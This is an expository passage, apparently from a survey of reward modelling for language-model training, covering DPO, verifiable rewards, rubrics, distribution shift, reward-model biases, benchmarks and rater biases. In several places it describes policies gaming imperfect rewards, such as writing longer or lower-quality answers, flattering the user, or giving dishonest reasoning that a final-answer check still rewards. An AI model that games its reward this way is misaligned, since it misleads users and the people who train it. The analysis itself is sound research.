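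The earlier example with two answers shows that the two routes give the same result. The reference policy gave the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards were 0 and 2, and with β = 1 the optimal policy gave them probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The implicit rewards of that policy are log(0.55/0.9), or about −0.49, and log(0.45/0.1), or about 1.51. They differ by 2, as the original rewards do. Both are 0.49 lower than the originals, but adding a constant to every reward for a prompt makes no difference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

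Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted chance of each choice is 0.5. Each step then makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The step size is proportional to how wrong the prediction was, as in a reward model. This weighting matters because a simpler version without it could make the model degenerate.

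DPO is much easier to run than PPO. PPO needs a reward model and usually another network that predicts future reward, and it has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the policy, the reference policy and a file of comparisons. DPO did at least as well as PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

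But DPO competes with reinforcement learning more than with learned rewards. It fits a reward to the same human choices under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so misleading comparisons affect it in much the same way, and over-optimisation is still possible. If all raters choose the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability for that answer approaches 1, whatever the value of β. DPO's comparisons also usually involve answers from the reference policy, so nothing scores the new kinds of answer the policy begins to write as training changes it. A separate reward model can score answers on-policy, meaning as the current policy produces them, though not necessarily well.

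### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable rewards are a more serious alternative because they can work without human preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the approach keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check that gives a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the check typically extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored solution, while for code it runs tests.

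This avoids the cost and inconsistency of raters, but an exact score can still reward the wrong thing, as in the boat race. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a correct number even if the explanation before it is confused or dishonest. Some so-called verifiers are also learned models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes using a model to check answers in science and mathematics. Over 450 training steps, this gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker did, presumably because a model can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

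Yin and colleagues tested how well verifiers and learned reward models each work on prompts usually paired with the other. Most comparisons change both the prompts and the reward, which makes it hard to tell which one made the difference, so they varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic fields, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a scoring model with 8 billion parameters that never saw the correct answers. Every run used PPO with no KL penalty.

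The table gives some of their results as percentages. AIME is a hard American mathematics competition and HumanEval tests programming. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, measures how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4's.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
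| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Academic questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Academic questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half maths with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
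| Maths with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Surprisingly, training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Verifier training improved open-ended answers a good deal over the pretrained model, which could barely hold a conversation, but the gains levelled off well below the reward model's results. More verifiable data did not seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained from the same base on 46 times as many academic questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

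Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness and sound reasoning. The results could also mean that the pretrained model was already able to solve these problems and that almost any sensible reward brings out the ability. Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, though the prompts contained almost no programming. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH-500 from 71.6 to 76.4. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training, so the gains do not come from tidier formatting.

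The best mathematics result came from using the verifier first and the reward model second. But the two-stage runs had twice as much training as the single-stage runs, so the comparison between them isn't fair. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the lead of 83.2 over 79.8 could partly be luck. The order does seem to matter for chat, because a final stage of mathematics reduced the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2.

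The advantage on open-ended answers is harder to dismiss. It persisted with an 8-billion-parameter model, with smaller reward models, and on a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, all the scores fell sharply, but the chat-trained model still scored 21.9 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 8.9 for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. However, all of these judges are language models, and they may favor some of the same features as the reward model that people don't. The figure of 5,000 prompts also excludes the large preference dataset used to train the reward model.

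Yin and colleagues tested small models giving single answers of at most 3,072 tokens. They did not test long reasoning or multi-step software work, where developers have had their greatest success with verifiable rewards, so the results provide little evidence about whether a reward model could replace a verifier there. The results do show fairly clearly that training with a verifier alone produces a poor conversational assistant.

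### Rubrics and general-purpose judges

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt that a language model uses to grade each answer. Rubrics are meant to bring some of the explicitness of a verifier to tasks that have no single correct answer. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a rubric system without using human comparisons or training a reward model.

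Before training, GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for each prompt. A smaller model finds any requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned phrase, and writes code to check them. During training, a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. In a separate step it also gives the whole answer a mark out of ten. When a prompt has checkable requirements, the reward is

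(rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

where each score runs from 0 to 1 and α sets the weight of the overall impression. For prompts with nothing to check, the code score drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α.

Suppose a prompt asks for an email of at most 100 words that declines an invitation without using the word "unfortunately". The rubric has criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, which the judge marks met, partly met and not met, respectively. The rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67. If the email is short enough but contains the banned word, the code score is 0.5. With an overall mark of 8 out of 10 and α = 1, the reward is (0.67 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.66.

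Weng and colleagues keep the overall mark because an answer can satisfy every criterion separately and still not work as a whole, though the mark may seem like a partial return to the vague judgement that rubrics are meant to replace. They reduce its weight as training goes on.

The system judges fixed answers about as well as a trained reward model. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scorer ranks good answers above flawed ones, it averaged 85.1%, against 84.1% for the same Skywork model that Yin and colleagues used. On RM-Bench it scored 91.1%, against 92.8% for the Skywork model. Some categories showed larger gaps. The rubric system did better on mathematics (88.1% against 77.6%) and on following precise instructions (71.0% against 66.2%), while the trained model did better on factual accuracy, safety and especially staying on topic (98.4% against 82.7%). Most of the rubric system's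 accuracy comes from its judge, which scored 80.0% on RewardBench v2 and 87.5% on RM-Bench before Weng and colleagues added anything.

They then used the reward to train four models on 13,000 prompts. Average scores on five tests of writing, instruction following and general requests rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains are relative to each model's own starting point, so they show that the reward works but not that it works better than a trained reward model.

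It is also a slight exaggeration to call such a system free of human preferences, because the models that write the rubrics and grade the answers have been through post-training themselves, very likely with some human comparisons. The rubric makes some of the judge's standards visible and lets a developer edit a bad criterion, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only a number. But whether an email counts as "warm but firm" still depends on how a trained network interprets those words.

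### What developers use now

Published accounts of commercial training are patchy, but they agree that no single reward is sufficient. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on ChatGPT with signals from several sources, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI does not say which signals come from learned models, though a simple program probably could not measure helpfulness.

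Developers also have to decide how much each signal counts. OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the resulting behaviour, and an update that went wrong in April 2025 had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Yin and colleagues had to weigh signals on a smaller scale when they combined a verifier's 0 or 1 with a reward model's much larger scores. They divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two closer together. This is sensible, but it also sets how much a correct solution counts relative to a pleasant answer, and the comparisons provide no basis for choosing that weight.

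DeepSeek has gone further in replacing older reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses scoring models. Programs and test cases still handle tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek uses rubrics and a generative reward model, which is the policy itself. The same network writes answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations and produces very robust scores, but its description of the method includes no measurements to support this. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026), so the method is at least practical at full scale. But a network that judges its own answers may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

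Rewards also influence V4 less directly than they influenced InstructGPT. DeepSeek first uses reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding. It then trains the final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the final model generates. This step replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning in the previous version. The final model still picks up what the specialists learned from rewards, including any mistakes, but no reward is used to score its answers in this last stage.

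StepFun kept more of the older method. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes rule-based checks for logic, code and instruction following, and a generative reward model for tasks whose answers can't be verified. The reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. StepFun trained it on selected preference pairs, using a loss similar to the one used for scoring models. It sometimes reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, so StepFun added another model to penalise such cases during the reward model's training. Over 200 steps of policy training, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

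There is a good case that programs and rubrics are displacing learned rewards. Programs now supply the reward wherever a task has a checkable result, and Lambert reports that developers train leading models on such tasks for long stretches. Rubrics cover some of the other tasks. InstructGPT needed rankings for 33,000 prompts, while DeepSeek says it needs very few annotations. As general-purpose models get better at judging responses, fewer developers may see a reason to collect as many comparisons as before.

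The counterargument is that training has moved away from learned reward models only for tasks that are easy to check. Yin and colleagues could not get good conversation from a verifier, even with far more data. DeepSeek and StepFun both still use human judgements to train a judge for open-ended tasks. Weng and colleagues avoid that step by using a judge someone else trained.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a learned reward. Networks that turn an answer directly into a number are becoming less common, at least at these two developers. But for open-ended work, all three systems still rely on a trained network whose standards nobody has fully written down. This seems more important, because such a network can be wrong in ways its developers did not foresee. It is less clear whether the comparisons are still worth their cost. A useful experiment would train the same policy on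 the same open-ended prompts, once with a reward model and once with rubrics, then have people judge the results. Yin and colleagues did not include rubrics, and Weng and colleagues' main training results do not include a trained reward model.

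## How a reward model judges text unlike its training data

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores new answers that no person has judged. It was trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and what it learned from them carries over better to some kinds of text than to others.

### The policy changes and the reward model does not

Reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model, which usually also generated the answers that raters compared, so at first the reward model scores the kind of text it was trained on. After a few hundred updates, the policy may produce longer answers, use more lists, or often open with a phrase that was once rare, while the reward model's weights stay the same. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is used on differ from its training data.

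Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's answers would not solve the problem. No real network reproduces people's judgement exactly, so training finds the closest approximation. It measures closeness only on the starting policy's answers, so mistakes about answers that policy rarely writes barely affect the training loss. The reward model would need different weights to best approximate people's judgement of a later policy's answers, and more data from the starting policy only estimates the old weights more precisely.

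Suppose an answer with d units of detail is worth 4d − d² to readers, which peaks at 4 when d = 2 and then falls. Suppose also that the reward model can represent only straight lines and is trained on the starting policy's answers, which all have between 0 and 1 units of detail. Over that range the true value rises from 0 to 3, so the best line has a slope of about 3. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward more detail. At d = 4 the reward is about 12, but the answer is worth nothing to readers. Training on a million more comparisons of short answers would not change the slope. Real networks are far more flexible than a straight line, so their errors are harder to spot.

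*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a reward model loses on text unlike its training data. A strong public reward model served as the gold reward, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. One of these was trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many language models. It ranked 76.2% of pairs from that collection correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy they were about to train, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the drop occurs because two answers from the same small model are often about equally good, which makes them harder to rank. Even a reward model trained entirely on this policy's answers ranked only 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. The difference between UltraFeedback and the policy's own answers therefore accounts for about 7 points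 of the drop, and this was measured before reinforcement learning had changed the policy.

One remedy is to have people compare the policy's newest answers, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the policy then determines the data that shape its own reward. Once the policy stops writing varied answers, new comparisons contain little that could correct an error. Developers also have to decide how often to collect comparisons. Without labelled examples of the policy's current answers, they may not notice that the scores have become unreliable.

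Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for the shift without new labels. Every 100,000 answers, they retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarised Reddit posts. Its summaries got a higher gold reward than the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary PPO.

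The reweighting was extremely gentle, which weakens the evidence that the shift causes the damage. To stop the weights from varying wildly, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair a thousand times more likely under the new policy counted less than 1% more. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Most of the gain may therefore have come from letting the policy move further from the original.

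The shift doesn't always do visible harm. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy using a language model's judgements as the reward, and checked all 25,600 of the policy's training answers against an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to write answers the judge overrated. However, the run was short, and its questions had definite answers, which makes judging easier.

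### Why the scores carry over at all

A reward model can judge unfamiliar text because it learned to detect most of the differences it relies on during pretraining, including those between fluent and garbled text, polite and rude text and, to some extent, true and false statements. It mainly has to learn from raters' comparisons which of these differences matter to them.

Researchers can test how a reward model judges unfamiliar text by freezing the pretrained network and training only the last layer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from this approach with a model that processes images and text. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) used it to compare datasets, training a separate last layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections and testing all four on UltraFeedback. A wide gap between preferred and rejected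 answers was not enough for good accuracy, because the training comparisons also had to connect with the kinds of answers in the test.

Training the layers before the last one can even destroy useful knowledge. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares two versions of large reward models trained on a weaker model's labels for HelpSteer3. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other stayed closer to its pretrained hidden states. The researchers then froze both and fitted a new last layer to each, using the true labels. The version that had stayed closer predicted preferences 4.1 points better on HelpSteer3, and 4.9 and 0.9 points better on two datasets that neither version had trained on.

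How well a reward model scores unfamiliar text depends on how that text differs from its training data. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a network that uses the record of an AI agent's work to predict whether the agent will succeed. It measured how often the network ranked a successful run above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On runs by an agent model missing from the training data, the network averaged 0.795 after training on runs by one other model and 0.835 after training on runs by two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar models. On an unfamiliar benchmark, it did no better than the same network without this training. The network predicts success rather than human preference, but it makes sense that a new writer on a familiar task is easier to judge than a new task.

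Generative reward models show a similar weakness. After training on three specialist domains, the models in *RM-OPD* (2026) improved only from 59.4% to 61.0% accuracy at judging ordinary chat. On creative writing, the paper's new method beat another way of training on the same domains by 5.3 points at picking the best of several answers, but lost by 2.8 points at comparing two.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for broad transfer. The researchers trained reward models on forum votes, treating the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. One model trained only on 800,000 pairs from the mathematics board of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It predicted chatbot users' choices 62.9% of the time, slightly better than the 60.2% of ArmoRM, a public reward model trained on conventional preference data. ArmoRM did better on the original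 RewardBench (89.8% against 83.3%), but the mathematics model still did surprisingly well given its narrow training data. People who vote on proofs and people who chat with an assistant presumably both like answers that are correct, clear and relevant.

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs. With more data, the models kept getting better at rejecting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, and the larger ones also improved on questions with known answers. The researchers found no such trend on tests of subjective preference. They suggest that larger training runs made the models more neutral about style, whereas the judgements in some of these tests favoured longer or richer answers. Another possible reason is that votes from one community contain little information about tastes that people don't share.

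Transfer to new raters is harder to assess. InstructGPT's reward models were only about 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of raters outside the training data, but the same company had hired and instructed both groups. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a network that adapts to a new person from examples of that person's choices. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer will keep making errors about some people, however many comparisons it receives. This is because the transformer averages a person's choices and applies a fixed linear rule to the average, but the average is not linearly related to the person's tastes.

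Sun and colleagues show that adding response times can remove the error, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference. In their setting, ordinary logistic regression on one person's choices would also recover that person's tastes given enough data, so the obstacle is the simplified transformer. Their view that the result shows a limit on what comparisons can reveal therefore seems too strong.

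Judgements of quality also transfer between languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) explains that this is plausible because a good English answer is usually still good in Spanish, and multilingual pretraining lets the reward model process both. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reward models trained on English comparisons scored higher on average than those trained on comparisons in the test language. English preference data can therefore be a reasonable substitute when data in the target language are scarce, though an answer's tone may not translate as well as its accuracy.

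*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, is much more pessimistic and calls generalisation very limited. In one experiment it cites, replacing some words in the answers with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. The implicit rewards that DPO learns lost up to 7% in accuracy on answers from a different policy, and generalised worse than separate reward models. These results are largely compatible with the successes, because a model that falls from 72% to 66% still ranks most pairs correctly, which is enough to count as transfer in a benchmark. It is less clear that this is enough for training, which pushes the policy towards answers that score highly, including those scored highly by mistake.

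### What else comes from pretraining

Pretraining also gives reward models leanings that no rater expressed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) revealed them by having ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Scoring every token guarantees finding the highest-scoring one-token answer.

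The ten models all ranked well on RewardBench but gave quite different answers. One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same comparisons, yet the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama-based model to forms of "Freedom". The models also tended to overvalue common tokens, and some gave very low scores to words for groups such as Jews, Black people and homosexuals. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that the low scores are a side effect of training for harmlessness. If such words appear in the comparisons mostly in hateful answers that raters reject, the reward model may learn to give the words themselves low scores.

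The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" more carefully. It used a psychologists' list of words for agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships with others, as in "family" and "friendship"). The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did when the question asked for the best thing, and the pattern reversed when it asked for the worst.

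The differences were moderate, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the rankings are roughly bell-shaped, a random one from the higher group would be higher than a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both families favoured communion overall. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

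Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced the difference to the underlying language models. Before any training on preferences, the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma gave these words different probabilities, in the same pattern. But the ten public reward models also differed in their training data and methods. To isolate the effect of the base model, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using the same comparisons and settings. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and used it to score its whole vocabulary.

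With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. On a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that closing the gap took roughly 100,000. The choice of dataset made little difference. A third base model, Qwen2.5, leaned toward communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 106,000 comparisons.

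By that measure, HelpSteer3's 40,000 pairs would leave much of the base model's leaning in place. This makes sense because the loss corrects only what the comparisons bear on, and a comparison of two emails or two summaries has very little to do with freedom or love. However, the experiments trained small added matrices instead of adjusting every weight, which may have helped the original leanings survive. Two public reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

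Nearly all of this evidence comes from single words, which is its main limitation. Reward models normally score whole answers to specific requests, and a slight preference for "Freedom" may have no effect on a recipe or a piece of code. The 2025 work found similar patterns in high-scoring sequences of several tokens. But Christian, Thompson and colleagues did not use their reward models to train policies, so we don't know how much of the leaning would appear in a finished assistant's answers.

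### What the benchmark scores measure

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that have already been judged. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused requests from real chatbot users. In five of its six domains (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and succeeds if the one correct answer gets the highest score.

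The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The second condition checks that the model doesn't strongly favour "red" over "green" for no reason. The overall score is the average of the six domains. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

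*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model ranks answers differently when the user wants something different. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then rewrote each request four times, so that each version made a different answer the right choice. One version of a question about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The prompt signals what the user wants, so the reward model doesn't have to guess.

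| Test | What counts as success | Chance level | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | The correct answer scores highest of four (Ties has its own rule) | 25% (except Ties) | 84.1% |
| RMGAP, pairwise | The suitable answer scores higher than one unsuitable answer | 50% | 69.97% |
| RMGAP, best-of-n | The suitable answer scores highest of four | 25% | 49.27% |

The best of 24 models on RMGAP chose the wrong answer about half the time. Best-of-n accuracy is lower than pairwise accuracy because the suitable answer has to win all three of its comparisons. A general-purpose model that scored answers one at a time was right in 20.0% of cases, which is below chance, perhaps because it often gave equal scores and a tie counts as a failure. Some of the other failures may be unclear cases, since language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the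 instances.

Two models can also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Skywork's Llama-based reward model scored higher than its Qwen-based counterpart of the same size on RewardBench 2 (84.1% to 78.4%), but lower on RMGAP's best-of-n measure (46.6% to 49.2%). A developer choosing between them would have to know whether users mostly need correct answers or answers in a particular style.

A benchmark is useful mainly if it predicts results in practice. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, drawing n answers from a policy and keeping the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, using each to select from 16 answers from the same policy. The average quality of the selected answers correlated strongly with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score (0.87).

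Reinforcement learning was much less predictable. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with PPO using 17 of the reward models. The policy's average score on nine tests began at 54.1, and decent reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about 60. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse, especially those that had started from a different model than the policy. This happened even when both came from the same pretrained Llama and differed only in their later training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model with a top model's recipe instead of downloading that model.

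That advice may be too cautious. Yin and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with a Llama-based Skywork reward model, and the policy's chat scores rose enormously. The mismatch may have mattered less because the policy started as a raw pretrained model with a lot of room to improve.

Higher benchmark accuracy does not always mean better best-of-n selection either. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that retraining a reward model on the policy's own checked outputs improved its choice of image captions but lowered its benchmark score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older tests had even lower correlations. All these correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six models were ranked, so they are probably very noisy.

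### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues capture this with reward variance. For one prompt, it is the average squared distance between the reward of an answer and the policy's mean reward, with each answer weighted by how likely the policy is to write it:

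reward variance = Σ π(y | x) × (r(x, y) − mean reward)²

The variance is low when the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, even if the scores are in the right order. Suppose the policy can write three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Reward from model A | Reward from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
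| Fair | 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean reward | | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000049 | 0.144 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B ranks only two correctly because it puts the poor answer above the fair one. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per answer, the first push on an answer equals its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The good answer gets a push of 0.2 × 0.011 = 0.0022 from model A and 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.148 from model B. The second push is about 67 times as large, so the policy learns to write the good answer much faster with model B, even though model B is less accurate.

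Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for any language model that chooses tokens in the usual way, assuming very small training steps and exact gradients. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

C × V^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and properties of the network. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof builds on an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. It adds that the gradient can't grow quickly either, so training stays slow for some time.

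If the example's prompt were the only one, V^(−1/3) would be about 27 for model A and 1.9 for model B, so the minimum time would be 14 times longer with model A. The cube root makes the dependence fairly mild, since V has to fall a thousandfold for the bound to rise tenfold. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the bound is only a minimum, and it doesn't guarantee learning the right thing either.

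Multiplying model A's rewards by 50 would not necessarily solve the problem. GRPO rescales rewards in a similar way when it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. A policy learns from a limited sample of answers, so its estimate of the gradient is noisy, and scaling up the rewards also scales up the noise. When Razin and colleagues multiplied the rewards in preliminary experiments, the pattern of results did not change.

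The main experiment used seven rewards, all adjusted to the same overall scale, to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Five came from reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback's. The sixth was the gold reward itself, and the seventh was a flattened copy that kept the gold reward's rankings but shrank the differences between scores. The table shows five of the seven.

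| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

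Despite its perfect rankings, the flattened reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Over the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models even worked better than the gold reward. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations leave out the gold reward. With only six rewards, one of them flattened on purpose, the negative correlation is not evidence that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the learned reward models' advantage faded.

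These results help explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n performance much better than PPO performance. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are. PPO also needs the scores to differ enough among the answers the policy is likely to write.

In the training runs for *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote eight answers to each question, and in 57% of cases all eight were right or all eight were wrong. An accurate reward gives nearly the same score to every answer in such a group, so the policy learns very little from it. More varied questions, or ones closer to the limit of the policy's ability, would probably help more than a better judge.

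The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy, so a reward model that suits one policy may not suit another. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on several policies of up to about 3 billion, and the best reward model differed between policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose more during training than those of any other reward model, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise with them.

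## Errors that come from the comparisons themselves

Many of the failures described so far occur because a reward model wrongly predicts what raters would choose. But even a model that predicted every choice correctly would give a misspecified reward if those choices did not reflect what developers want. This can happen when raters favour superficial features, miss errors, have different preferences from one another, or answer a slightly different question from the one developers care about.

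### Length, lists and agreement

Raters usually work quickly, and they notice that an answer is long or neatly laid out well before they can tell whether it is right. Raters preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' feedback-trained models partly because they were longer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a clearer failure from earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a reward model on StackExchange votes. The policy they trained against it wrote longer answers of lower quality.

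Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and raters' choices doesn't prove that raters like length for its own sake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from information by having a language model rewrite each answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten by the model and differed mainly in that feature. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis".

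The researchers made pairs for 100 questions per feature and had three people judge each pair. They compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork preference data. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, a feature's strength had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

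The 39.4% figure probably overstates the problem. People were about evenly split on whether they liked the more agreeable answers, and where raters are split, the majority of three votes is partly luck. Even a very good reward model would often disagree with that majority.

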